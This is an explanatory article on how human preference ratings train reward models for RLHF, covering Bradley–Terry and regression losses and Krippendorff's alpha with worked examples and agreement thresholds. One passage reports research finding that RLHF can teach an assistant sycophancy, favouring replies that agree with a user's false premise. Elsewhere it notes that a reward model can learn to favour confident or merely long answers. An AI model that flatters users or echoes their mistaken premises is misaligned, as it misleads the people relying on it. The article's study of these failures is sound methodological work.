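# Rater agreement and reliability in human preference data for training reward models

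## How human judgments train a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how good or safe people would judge the response to be. Developers of AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They pay people, called raters, to score or compare responses. They fit a reward model to these judgments, called preference data, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model. This method is appealing because nobody has to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

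A reward model trained on human judgments depends on its raters, who often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. The effect of this disagreement on the model depends on the form of the judgments and the training rule that turns them into numbers.

### From the rater's screen to the record

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a user who asks an assistant how to become a serial killer. Reply A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Reply B answers the question and is more complete and better structured.

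Raters can record their judgments of these replies in two forms. A Likert rating scores one reply at a time on a short ordered scale. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, for example, A might get a 5 and B a 1. A pairwise choice is a judgment of which reply is better, sometimes with a strength such as "slightly" or "much". In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both forms for the same responses, though only on ordinary, harmless prompts. Their raters first scored each response on several five-point scales, including helpfulness. They then picked one of six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh if neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice. The two forms carried different information, since raters still showed a consistent preference for one response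 in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

Ranking is a quicker way to get pairwise choices. To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. But all 36 come from one person in one sitting, so they provide much less evidence than 36 independent choices would. When the researchers mixed and shuffled the pairs from different prompts, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

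Preference labels also depend on what raters take "better" to mean. In the serial killer example, B is more helpful and A is more harmless, so a rater who can make only one choice has to decide how to weigh the two qualities. Dai and colleagues had raters judge them separately. Raters first marked each reply safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it cleared all 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the two replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset with more than 28 raters, keeps both rankings and adds three levels of harm. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) instead separates the two qualities by conversation. In some conversations, raters sought help and chose the more helpful response at each step. In others, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose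 the more *harmful* response, so the chosen response in that dataset is the worse one.

Very little of the detail in a rater's judgment is used in training. The usual training record contains a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Lambert notes that even when raters used an eight-point preference scale, developers commonly kept only which response they preferred.

### Two training rules

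The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r. Training adjusts the model to minimize a loss, which is a measure of error.

With Likert ratings the natural loss is the squared error, and the method is ordinary regression:

$$\text{loss} = (r(\text{reply}) - \text{score})^2$$

Suppose four raters score reply B for safety as 1, 1, 1 and 3. The value of r that minimizes the total squared error is the mean, 1.5. This is the right value if all four raters are estimating the same quantity with small random errors. But if three raters think B is dangerous and the fourth thinks it contains nothing that can't be found in a crime novel, 1.5 is a compromise that doesn't represent any rater's view.

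Pairwise choices need a rule that connects rewards to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose:

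$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Take the harmlessness choice, where the rater prefers the refusal. An untrained model might output r(A) = 0.2 and r(B) = 0.7. The difference is −0.5, the model's probability for A is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises r(A) and lowers r(B). Once they stand at 1.5 and −0.5 the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is down to 0.13. (Had the rater chosen B, the loss at that point would be 2.13.)

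A Bradley–Terry reward has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 to the rewards of both responses doesn't change the predicted preference between them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point, which they did by shifting the rewards so that the answers their raters had written averaged zero. In one of Wang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry models, the rewards ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and each could be interpreted only by comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The rewards from their regression models typically stayed within the 0-to-4 range of the training scores, where 4 means perfectly helpful.

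Under Bradley–Terry, the more raters disagree about a pair, the closer together its rewards end up. If three raters in four choose A, the loss is smallest when the model's probability that A is preferred is 0.75, which means a reward difference of about 1.1. If they split evenly, the best difference is zero. If all four choose A, no finite difference is best, and the difference keeps growing until other data limit it or training ends.

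Giving two replies the same reward when raters split evenly is sensible if the raters hesitated between nearly equal replies. It fits the serial killer example poorly when raters have only a single "better" button. Half the raters might firmly choose A because it is safe, and the other half might just as firmly choose B because it does what the user wanted. The model would then give both replies the same reward, even though none of the raters thinks they are equally good.

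Dai and colleagues avoid this by training a reward model on the helpfulness choices and a separate cost model on the harmlessness choices. The cost model gives higher numbers to more harmful replies, and an extra term in its loss uses the safe and unsafe labels to set the boundary between the two at zero. Ideally, B gets a high reward and a positive cost, while A gets a lower reward and a negative cost. The final stage of training then aims to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a limit.

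The evidence suggests that the two rules work about equally well. Wang and colleagues trained regression and Bradley–Terry models on matched data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error on scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in ordering pairs. However, the proof requires a ground-truth score for every response, and disagreement among raters casts doubt on whether such scores exist.

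Regression on scores differs from training on pairwise choices mainly in assuming that raters use the scale the same way. Suppose a lenient rater would score response A, a refusal, 5 for safety and response B, a guide to murder, 3, while a strict rater would score them 3 and 1. They agree on the order and the gap. But raters seldom score every response, and if the lenient rater scores only B and the strict rater only A, both responses get a 3. Regression would then train the reward model to score them equally. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because both raters would pick A, and this is probably the best argument for using them.

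*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number determines them, only the difference in rewards matters, and judgments of different pairs are independent and unaffected by who the rater was. The book adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Under the last assumption, a careless rater's choices count as much as a careful rater's.

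### Agreement, consistency and validity

Three properties of human judgments are easy to confuse. *Agreement* is how often, or how closely, different raters give the same judgment of the same item. *Reliability* is how closely other raters, or the same raters at another time, would reproduce the judgments. *Validity* is whether the judgments measure what they are meant to measure.

Researchers can observe agreement directly, but they have to infer reliability from it. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, say that the more that independent observers agree, and the more items they judge, the safer it is to treat their data as exchangeable with data from other observers. This inference depends on the observers being independent. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that letting people discuss how to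 interpret their instructions produces deceptively high agreement, because newcomers with only the written instructions might not match it. Ouyang and colleagues answered their raters' questions in a shared chat room, which is a reasonable way to run a project but makes agreement within the team a weaker guide to how a new team would judge.

Stability, Krippendorff's term for a rater's consistency over time, differs from agreement between raters. Two raters might judge the serial killer pair in March and again in June. If one chooses A both times and the other chooses B both times, each is consistent but they never agree. They could also both choose A in March and B in June, in which case they agree each time but neither is consistent. A project that has each rater judge a pair only once can't detect this reversal.

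Raters can agree with each other and be consistent over time without their judgments being valid. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that "two observers of the same event may well share the same prejudice" and both be wrong. Suppose a user writes that a double dose of paracetamol is harmless if taken with food, and asks how often to take it. One reply accepts the premise and gives a confident schedule, while the other explains that food does not protect the liver. Four raters with no medical training all choose the first reply because they find it clear and friendly and the second one fussy, and they would make the same choice a month later. Despite perfect agreement and consistency, their judgments train the reward model to favour a dangerous answer.

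The example is invented, but it illustrates a familiar weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a reward model can learn a general rule that agreeing is good from a preference for replies that match the user's premise. Invalid judgments are usually caught by comparing them with a trusted standard, but there is little need for raters where such a standard exists, and Krippendorff observes that one rarely does.

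Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that whether judgments are valid comes logically before how to combine them, because people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot.

### The fixed-scale assumption

The training rules rely mainly on the assumption that a given score means the same thing for every rater, at every time and for every kind of response. This can be called the fixed-scale assumption, and its three parts can fail separately.

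Part of the assumption is that a 3 from one rater means the same as a 3 from another. The lenient and strict raters above violate it. Pairwise choices remove the problem of leniency, but "better" must still mean the same thing to every rater, and in the serial killer example it may not.

Preference data is usually treated as if a rating of 3 means the same thing in the first week as in the tenth. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the usual assumption that each pair of responses has one stable probability of the first being preferred, and that every label is a noisy sample of it. They hypothesize, but have not measured, that stressful working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction for long periods, in which case averaging would not remove the shift. Developers also sometimes change the standard themselves. Ouyang and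 colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user while collecting training data, then told raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A rater who followed the instructions perfectly could therefore have reversed their preference between the same two responses.

Regression with squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. That is doubtful on a safety scale, where the top step might separate a curt refusal from a good one, while the bottom step separates working instructions for causing harm from a vaguely menacing answer. Hayes and Krippendorff require a measure of reliability to use the information in a scale with nothing "spuriously added nor ignored". Both errors can also occur when preference data is used for training, since regression may add distances that raters never had in mind, and keeping only the winner discards any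 distances they did express.

Pairwise training can also use the strength of a rater's preference. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss that subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3 from the reward difference for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". At a reward difference of 2, a "much better" label gives a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 under the plain rule, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. The margin of 3 is just the number attached to that option on the rater's screen. In their tests of models trained from scratch, adding the margin didn't improve the overall RewardBench score, which was 91.5 for both versions. Multiplying the loss by the same number instead, which gives strong preferences more weight without setting a required distance between rewards, raised the score to 92.7. This is only one benchmark, but the result fits the suspicion that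 preference strength works better as a weight than as a distance.

There are four main views of what disagreement between raters means. The strictest holds that ratings are unfit for use if their Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient of agreement that allows for chance, falls below a set value. A more relaxed statistical view treats disagreement as random error, which shrinks as developers collect and combine more judgments. Specialists in educational and psychological testing tend to attribute much of it to raters using the scale differently, which a model can estimate and correct for each rater. Some researchers hold that disagreement often reflects real differences between people, so removing it destroys some of the information in the ratings.

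## Krippendorff's alpha as a test that quality ratings must pass

The requirement that raters show agreement before their ratings are used comes from content analysis, the branch of communication research in which trained readers sort material such as news stories and broadcasts into categories. The best-known advocate of this requirement is Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, whose coefficient alpha measures that agreement.

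### Why agreement comes first

Hayes and Krippendorff hold that people can trust conclusions from human judgments "only after demonstrating their reliability". Reliability must be demonstrated because unreliable ratings look just like reliable ones. A column of scores from 1 to 4 looks the same whether it reflects the responses or the habits of the raters. Krippendorff observes that users notice unreliability directly only when they run into trouble, and by then they have already drawn their conclusions or, in this case, trained their reward model. The only way to test reliability beforehand is to have other people repeat the scoring and compare the results.

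Krippendorff also writes that perfectly replicable data would let an analyst apply the rating instructions in reverse, working out from a score what the rated material must have been like. Reward models need something close to this, because developers train them on the scores of a limited set of responses and then use them on many more that no rater will see. If a 4 doesn't correspond to anything describable in a response, nobody can say what the model's high scores mean. This argument assumes only that a score that depends on who gave it is not a fact about the response, which is a weaker claim than that every response has a true quality.

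Krippendorff sets conditions on how a project must collect ratings for their agreement to count as evidence. The raters must work independently, have the same written instructions "and only these", and have qualifications common enough for the project to replace any of them. Each condition rules out a way for raters to agree for reasons other than the instructions. Close acquaintances may share tastes, and people with a stake in the result may lean the same way. Raters may also agree because of unwritten training, which a team can't pass on. Settling doubtful cases by consensus removes disagreements before anyone can count them.

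Replaceability matters most for preference data because projects often have several raters judge a small sample and only one rater judge the rest. Agreement on the sample is evidence about the remaining ratings only if the raters are interchangeable. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) argue in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes* that a reliability test should predict how a scheme will perform in general, not just with the few people who took part in the trial.

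Researchers who label language data often break these rules. Artstein and Poesio list some common practices, such as adding to the instructions while the work is under way, using long-term collaborators as raters and deciding by majority vote. The one departure they defend is using experts, because some judgments are too subtle for anyone else to make, but they still want evidence that other experts of the same kind would agree. That seems right for reward models too. If nurses rate medical answers for a project, it needs evidence that other nurses would give similar ratings, and evidence that people without medical training agree would add little.

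### From a table of ratings to a coefficient

The percentage of matching judgments is a poor measure of agreement because some matches would occur by luck. In the smallest example in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers each give ten items a 0 or a 1 and agree on six. Their alpha is only 0.095 because 14 of their 20 judgments are 0s, and they would often have matched even if they had ignored the items.

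Alpha compares two amounts of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average disagreement between scores from different raters for the same response. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average disagreement between any two scores in the pool, whichever responses they belong to. If raters always agree, $D_o$ is zero and alpha is 1. Alpha is 0 if scores for the same response differ as much as scores picked at random from the pool, and negative if they differ more.

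A standard teaching example can be read as a set of quality ratings. Three raters score 15 responses from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and each rater sees only some of the responses.

| Response | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8 | R9 | R10 | R11 | R12 | R13 | R14 | R15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | – | – | – | – | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – | 3 |
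| Ben | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cara | – | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |

The table has 27 scores. Only Ben scored response 1, so his score of 1 can't be paired and is excluded, leaving 26 pairable scores on 12 responses.

The next step is to build a coincidence table, which counts how often each score occurs alongside each other score on the same response. For every response, list all the ordered pairs of scores from different raters, and give each pair a weight of 1 divided by one less than the number of raters who scored that response:

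$$o_{ck} = \sum_u \frac{\text{number of } c\text{–}k \text{ pairs in response } u}{m_u - 1}$$

Here $m_u$ is the number of scores that response *u* received. Response 9 has two scores, both 2. They make two ordered pairs, Ana–Cara and Cara–Ana, each with a weight of 1, so response 9 adds 2 to the cell for 2 and 2. Response 8, with a 1 and a 3, adds 1 to the cell for 1 and 3 and 1 to the cell for 3 and 1. Response 6 has scores of 3, 3 and 4, which make six ordered pairs (two 3–3, two 3–4 and two 4–3). Each pair has a weight of one half, so response 6 adds 1 to each of those three cells.

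The weights ensure that every score counts once. Without them, a response with three raters would contribute six pairs and a response with two raters only two. Adding up all 12 responses gives this table:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| **2** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | 7 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 26 |

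The diagonal holds the agreements, 20 out of 26. The raters' names have disappeared, as they should if the raters are interchangeable.

Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, which is useful for preference data because hardly anyone rates every response. But if a rater skips the hardest responses, alpha misses the disagreements they would have caused and comes out too high.

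The two disagreements are then

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c}\sum_{k} n_c\, n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}$$

where $n$ is 26, $n_c$ and $n_k$ are the totals for each score, and $\delta^2_{ck}$ is the difference function, which sets how serious a disagreement between scores *c* and *k* is. The simplest choice counts every disagreement as 1. Six of the 26 coincidences lie off the diagonal, so $D_o$ is 6/26, or 0.231. Of the 650 ordered pairs that the pool of 26 scores can form, 486 don't match, so $D_e$ is 0.748. Alpha is 1 − 0.231/0.748, or 0.691.

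The factor $n - 1$ corrects for small samples. A score can't form a pair with itself, so only 25 of the 26 scores remain after the first draw. Using 26 for both draws would understate the expected disagreement and lower alpha to 0.679. With thousands of scores, the correction makes no practical difference.

### How serious is a disagreement?

Ana and Ben's scores for response 8 (1 and 3) are further apart than Ana and Cara's for response 15 (3 and 4). The alpha of 0.691 counts both disagreements equally because it treats the scores as unordered categories. Three of Krippendorff's difference functions are candidates for quality ratings.

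The *nominal* function asks only whether two scores match:

$$\delta^2_{ck} = 0 \text{ if } c = k, \text{ and } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

The *interval* function squares the distance between them, so a two-point disagreement is four times as serious as a one-point disagreement:

$$\delta^2_{ck} = (c-k)^2$$

The *ordinal* function uses only the order of the scores and measures distance by how many of the pooled scores lie between the two:

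$$\delta^2_{ck} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

The formula adds up the pooled scores from *c* to *k*, counting only half of those at the two ends, and squares the total. From 1 to 3 in the example, the total is half of the seven 1s, all four 2s and half of the ten 3s, which makes 12.5, and its square is 156.25.

Since the coincidence table is symmetrical, half of it is enough for the calculation:

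| Scores | Observed, $o_{ck}$ | $n_c \times n_k$ | Nominal | Ordinal | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 30.25 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 156.25 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 35 | 1 | 400 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 210.25 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 56.25 | 1 |

The formula for alpha reduces to

$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\,\frac{\sum o_{ck}\,\delta^2_{ck}}{\sum n_c\, n_k\,\delta^2_{ck}}$$

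and the three results are

- nominal: 1 − 25 × 3 / 243 = **0.691**
- ordinal: 1 − 25 × 268.75 / 34,762 = **0.807**
- interval: 1 − 25 × 6 / 793 = **0.811**

With a pass mark of 0.80, the same 26 scores fail on the nominal function and pass on the other two. The result also depends on the function in a slightly larger example that Krippendorff works through, with four observers and 12 units. Alpha there is 0.743 on the nominal function, 0.815 on the ordinal, 0.849 on the interval, and 0.797 on a ratio function, which measures the distance between two scores relative to their size.

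For quality ratings, the nominal function is the hardest of the three to defend because it ignores the order of the scale. Hayes and Krippendorff point out that alpha rises above its nominal value when most disagreements are between neighbouring scores. They had five observers judge 40 newspaper articles on how competitive a political challenger seemed, from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Nominal alpha was 0.4765, while ordinal alpha was 0.7598, because the observers often chose different scores but largely agreed on the order. Researchers should choose the difference function before looking at the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick whichever one passes.

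Interval alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of scores within responses to the variance of all the scores, as Artstein and Poesio derive from the analysis of variance. In the example, the variance within responses is 0.23 and the total variance is 1.22, so about 19% of the variance is disagreement about the same response. Interval alpha squares the distances between scores, so large disagreements weigh much more than small ones. Response 8 alone accounts for two thirds of the observed disagreement, and without it interval alpha would be 0.93.

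That interpretation assumes that all steps on the scale are equal. Suppose the step from 3 to 4, from good to excellent, is worth twice as much as each of the others. Recoding the scores as 1, 2, 3 and 5 lowers interval alpha from 0.811 to 0.767, so the same ratings now fail. Regression with squared error also assumes equal steps, so interval alpha is the natural check on scores that a developer will use in such a regression. But if the assumption is wrong, both the check and the training will be wrong in the same way, and a good alpha won't reveal it.

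Ordinal alpha doesn't assume equal steps between scores. It bases the spacing on how often the pooled raters used each score, so the spacing changes with the mix of responses. Suppose the project adds ten mediocre responses, and two raters give every one of them a 2. The pool now has 24 scores of 2 instead of four, so the distance from 1 to 3 grows from 12.5 to 32.5, while the distance from 3 to 4 stays at 7.5. After squaring, Ana and Ben's unchanged disagreement over response 8 counts for almost 19 times as much as a disagreement between 3 and 4, up from 2.8 times. With the interval function, the ratio is four to one in both batches.

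Every version of alpha also depends on how much the responses vary in quality, because a narrow range leaves little expected disagreement to compare the observed disagreement with. In the example, six responses were scored by several raters and received no score below 3. Alpha for these six alone is 0.42, whichever of the three functions one uses. The raters and their scores are the same as before, but the bad responses, which were easy to tell from the good ones, are excluded. AI assistants' responses tend to improve from one round of data collection to the next, so alpha might fall because raters have become careless or just because the bad responses have disappeared.

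Artstein and Poesio found an extreme case of alpha's dependence on the difference function. They had people mark the stretch of a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred back to. For the same annotations, alpha was at least 0.998 when they measured the boundaries of the marked text by their position in the whole dialogue, but 0.122 when they measured the end of the stretch by its distance from the word itself. The first figure was high because two random positions in a long dialogue are usually far apart, which makes the expected disagreement very large. An alpha therefore means little unless its difference function is also reported.

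### What other coefficients count as disagreement

Reports on human ratings also use Cohen's kappa, weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation. These differ from alpha in how they weight disagreements and define chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa, in its basic form, compares two raters and treats all disagreements as equally serious. It estimates chance agreement from each rater's own distribution of scores, whereas alpha uses the pooled scores. Quadratic-weighted kappa estimates chance agreement the same way as basic kappa but weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the scores, as interval alpha does. The intraclass correlation is a family of coefficients that divide up the variance of numerical scores. Hayes and Krippendorff note that the original version, from 1901, equals interval alpha when there are two raters. The two main kinds of later version are absolute agreement,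 which counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement, and consistency, which ignores it.

The differences are clear when one rater is more lenient than the other. Suppose a strict rater gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally often over a large batch, and a lenient rater scores each item one point higher.

| Coefficient | How it grades a disagreement | What it takes as its baseline | Value in this case |
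|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | All equally serious | Each rater's own mix of scores | −0.29 |
| Interval alpha | Squared distance | The pooled scores | 0.45 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Squared distance | Each rater's own mix of scores | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Squared distance | Variance between responses, between raters and from error | 0.57 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | Squared distance, after removing constant differences | Variance between responses and from error | 1.00 |

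Weighted kappa and interval alpha are both computed from the same one-point gap on every response. Kappa is higher because its estimate of chance disagreement already includes one rater's greater leniency, which partly offsets the gap. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw, since a systematic difference between raters is evidence of unreliability and shouldn't improve the result.

Artstein and Poesio are more forgiving. They imagine an investor who consults an optimist and a pessimist. The two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, so their advice is less reproducible, but the investor has better reason to believe them when both say "buy". On this account, kappa gives some indication of how far to trust the judgments on which particular raters agree, and alpha of whether other raters would reproduce those judgments. Reproducibility matters more for a project that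 plans to have a changing workforce score responses one at a time.

In practice the choice between alpha and kappa usually matters less than the difference function. Artstein and Poesio needed a lot of experimentation to construct a table in which Cohen's kappa (0.8013) and Scott's pi (0.7995), a close relative of nominal alpha, fell on opposite sides of 0.80. In a study with 18 annotators, they found that alpha and a variant with a kappa-style idea of chance never differed beyond the third decimal place. Moving from the nominal to the ordinal function changed the result by 0.116 in the example of Ana, Ben and Cara. (Gwet's coefficients, which estimate chance differently again, matter mainly when one label is far more common than the rest.)

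### Where 0.667 and 0.80 come from

The usual rule has two cut-offs. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a page in the manual for a text-analysis program, gives Krippendorff's advice as of 2019, which is to aim for an alpha of 1, reject data below 0.667, and in most cases treat data as reliable at 0.800 or above. Researchers commonly use data between the cut-offs only for tentative conclusions. Neither cut-off follows from the mathematics of alpha. At 0.800, raters disagree a fifth as much as expected by chance, and at 0.667, a third as much.

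Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher threshold, 0.8, to a comment on page 147 of Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Content analysts often looked for a correlation between two variables that people had coded by hand, such as a newspaper's political slant and its coverage of strikes. Krippendorff remarked that such correlations tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding was below 0.8. His observation was about this one kind of statistical analysis, with samples of the size usual in that field.

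It then spread to research on language. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged computational linguists to report a kappa coefficient instead of the various percentages they had been using, and repeated both cut-offs. The article included Krippendorff's caveat that an acceptable level depends entirely on how the data will be used. Researchers took up the cut-offs more readily than the caveat, and by 2008 Reidsma and Carletta were complaining that people in the field treated 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off".

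Krippendorff's standard became stricter over the same period. Artstein and Poesio describe the 1980 wording about 0.67 as very tentative, and quote the 2004 edition of his textbook, which calls even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, which calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" agreement. A nominal alpha of 0.691 therefore counts as substantial agreement on that scale but is barely usable by Krippendorff's standard.

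What all versions of Krippendorff's rule share is that showing agreement better than chance isn't enough. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss that test as irrelevant, because ratings can beat chance easily and still be full of errors. The relevant comparison is with perfect agreement, and the question is how much imperfection the user can afford. (A small sample also leaves alpha itself uncertain, which calls for a confidence interval.)

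Krippendorff ties the cut-off for alpha to how the data will be used, because the acceptable level of unreliability depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A project could therefore reasonably set several cut-offs. Unreliable ratings of a response's tone might make the assistant a little too chatty, while unreliable ratings of whether a dosage instruction is safe could get someone hurt. An alpha of 0.75 might be good enough for the tone ratings but unacceptable for the dosage ratings, even in the same project with the same raters.

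### A content-analysis rule in reward model training

Craggs and McGee Wood reject universal thresholds, but they ask for more agreement when the data will train a system than when researchers will only look for correlations in it. They argue that a system trained on inconsistent labels will reproduce the inconsistency and add its own errors, and that the patterns it finds may be misleading or nonexistent. By this reasoning, developers of reward models should require more agreement than content analysts do.

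Reidsma and Carletta tested a similar worry by simulation and found it only partly justified. They generated 3,000 examples, each with one feature and a correct label from five options, and varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They corrupted the labels as imperfect raters might, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones.

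When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network could ignore the errors even at very low values of kappa. It scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because some of its apparent mistakes were the raters' own. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, so testing against the raters' labels made the network look better than it was. With a very strong link between feature and label, this overestimate occurred only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong links it occurred at values that researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak link it could occur above 0.8.

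So passing the 0.80 mark was neither necessary nor sufficient for good training data. The simulation was far simpler than a reward model, but the second result still applies, because developers often test a reward model on held-out judgments from the same raters who supplied the training data. If most of the raters mistake length for thoroughness, they could reach a high alpha, and the reward model would learn to favour long responses yet appear highly accurate on the held-out ratings.

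Reidsma and Carletta point out that Krippendorff's original remark about 0.8 assumed random disagreement, and that his 1980 textbook advised analysts to look for structure in the disagreements, for example by checking whether one rater differs from the rest and by calculating reliability separately for each category. They add a test that takes only the items on which two raters disagree and checks whether one rater's labels predict the other's. If they do, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn, but a negative result doesn't rule out a pattern, particularly when few items have two ratings.

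Artstein and Poesio reply that agreement coefficients are meant to test whether the instructions and categories are sound, not to predict whether a model can learn from the data. A model can learn well from labels that have no clear meaning. This is the best defence of alpha for reward models, and it supports using alpha earlier than most projects would. Suppose three raters read a written definition of "helpful", work alone and reach an alpha of 0.4 on a varied sample. Their ratings might still train a usable model if the disagreement is random. But the definition hasn't given them a shared idea of helpfulness, and the project would do better to find out why before it buys more ratings. A fixed cut-off is much harder to justify as a rule for discarding data that a project has already collected.

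A project can also work out its own cut-off. *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* describes a method for people who take time measurements from videos. Three experts made 300 measurements, which the researchers averaged to form a reference set. They then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different mixtures of random and systematic error, and calculated the worst error that could accompany any given alpha. They could then choose a threshold based on how much error they would accept, and it was much stricter than 0.80. When they tested a group of trained evaluators, all had alphas above 0.9, but one with relatively high error fell below the new threshold. The method depends on a trusted reference. A reward model developer could create one for mistakes planted in responses, such as a wrong dose or a false date, but not for how clear or pleasant a response is to read.

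## Measuring agreement on pairwise choices and rare safety labels

Krippendorff's cut-offs come from work with categories that meant the same thing for every item, which isn't true of much preference data. In pairwise choices the categories are just "first reply" and "second reply", and in safety labels one category can be many times as common as the other. Alpha works for both kinds of data, but its value can vary widely for reasons unrelated to how carefully the raters worked.

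### From raw agreement to alpha

Developers usually report agreement on pairwise choices as a plain percentage. Converting it to alpha is easy if raters choose the first reply about as often as the second. Two choices picked at random from the pool then differ half the time, so the expected disagreement is about 0.5. The observed disagreement is 1 − P, where P is the raw agreement, and so

$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{1-P}{0.5} = 2P - 1$$

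For balanced pairs, Krippendorff's alpha is about twice the agreement rate minus one. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters therefore gives an alpha of about 0.45, and 63% agreement gives about 0.26. Raters would have to agree on about 83% of pairs to reach Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667, and on 90% to reach 0.80. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives the same formula for Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi when both categories are equally common, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters for balanced pairs.

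An alpha of 0.45 could arise if raters always agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random, with equal odds, on the rest, so that they matched 72.6% of the time overall. Other patterns of disagreement can produce the same alpha.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured alpha on pairs from the "helpful" half of Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. They drew 1,000 pairs at random, leaving out the longest tenth, and had three people judge each one. The 300 participants, native English speakers recruited online, each judged ten pairs using instructions adapted from Anthropic's. Alpha was 0.25, which means two raters agreed on about 63% of pairs. All three raters agreed on only around 45% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A majority vote among three people choosing between two replies always produces a winner, so the voted labels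 alone don't show how often the raters disagreed.

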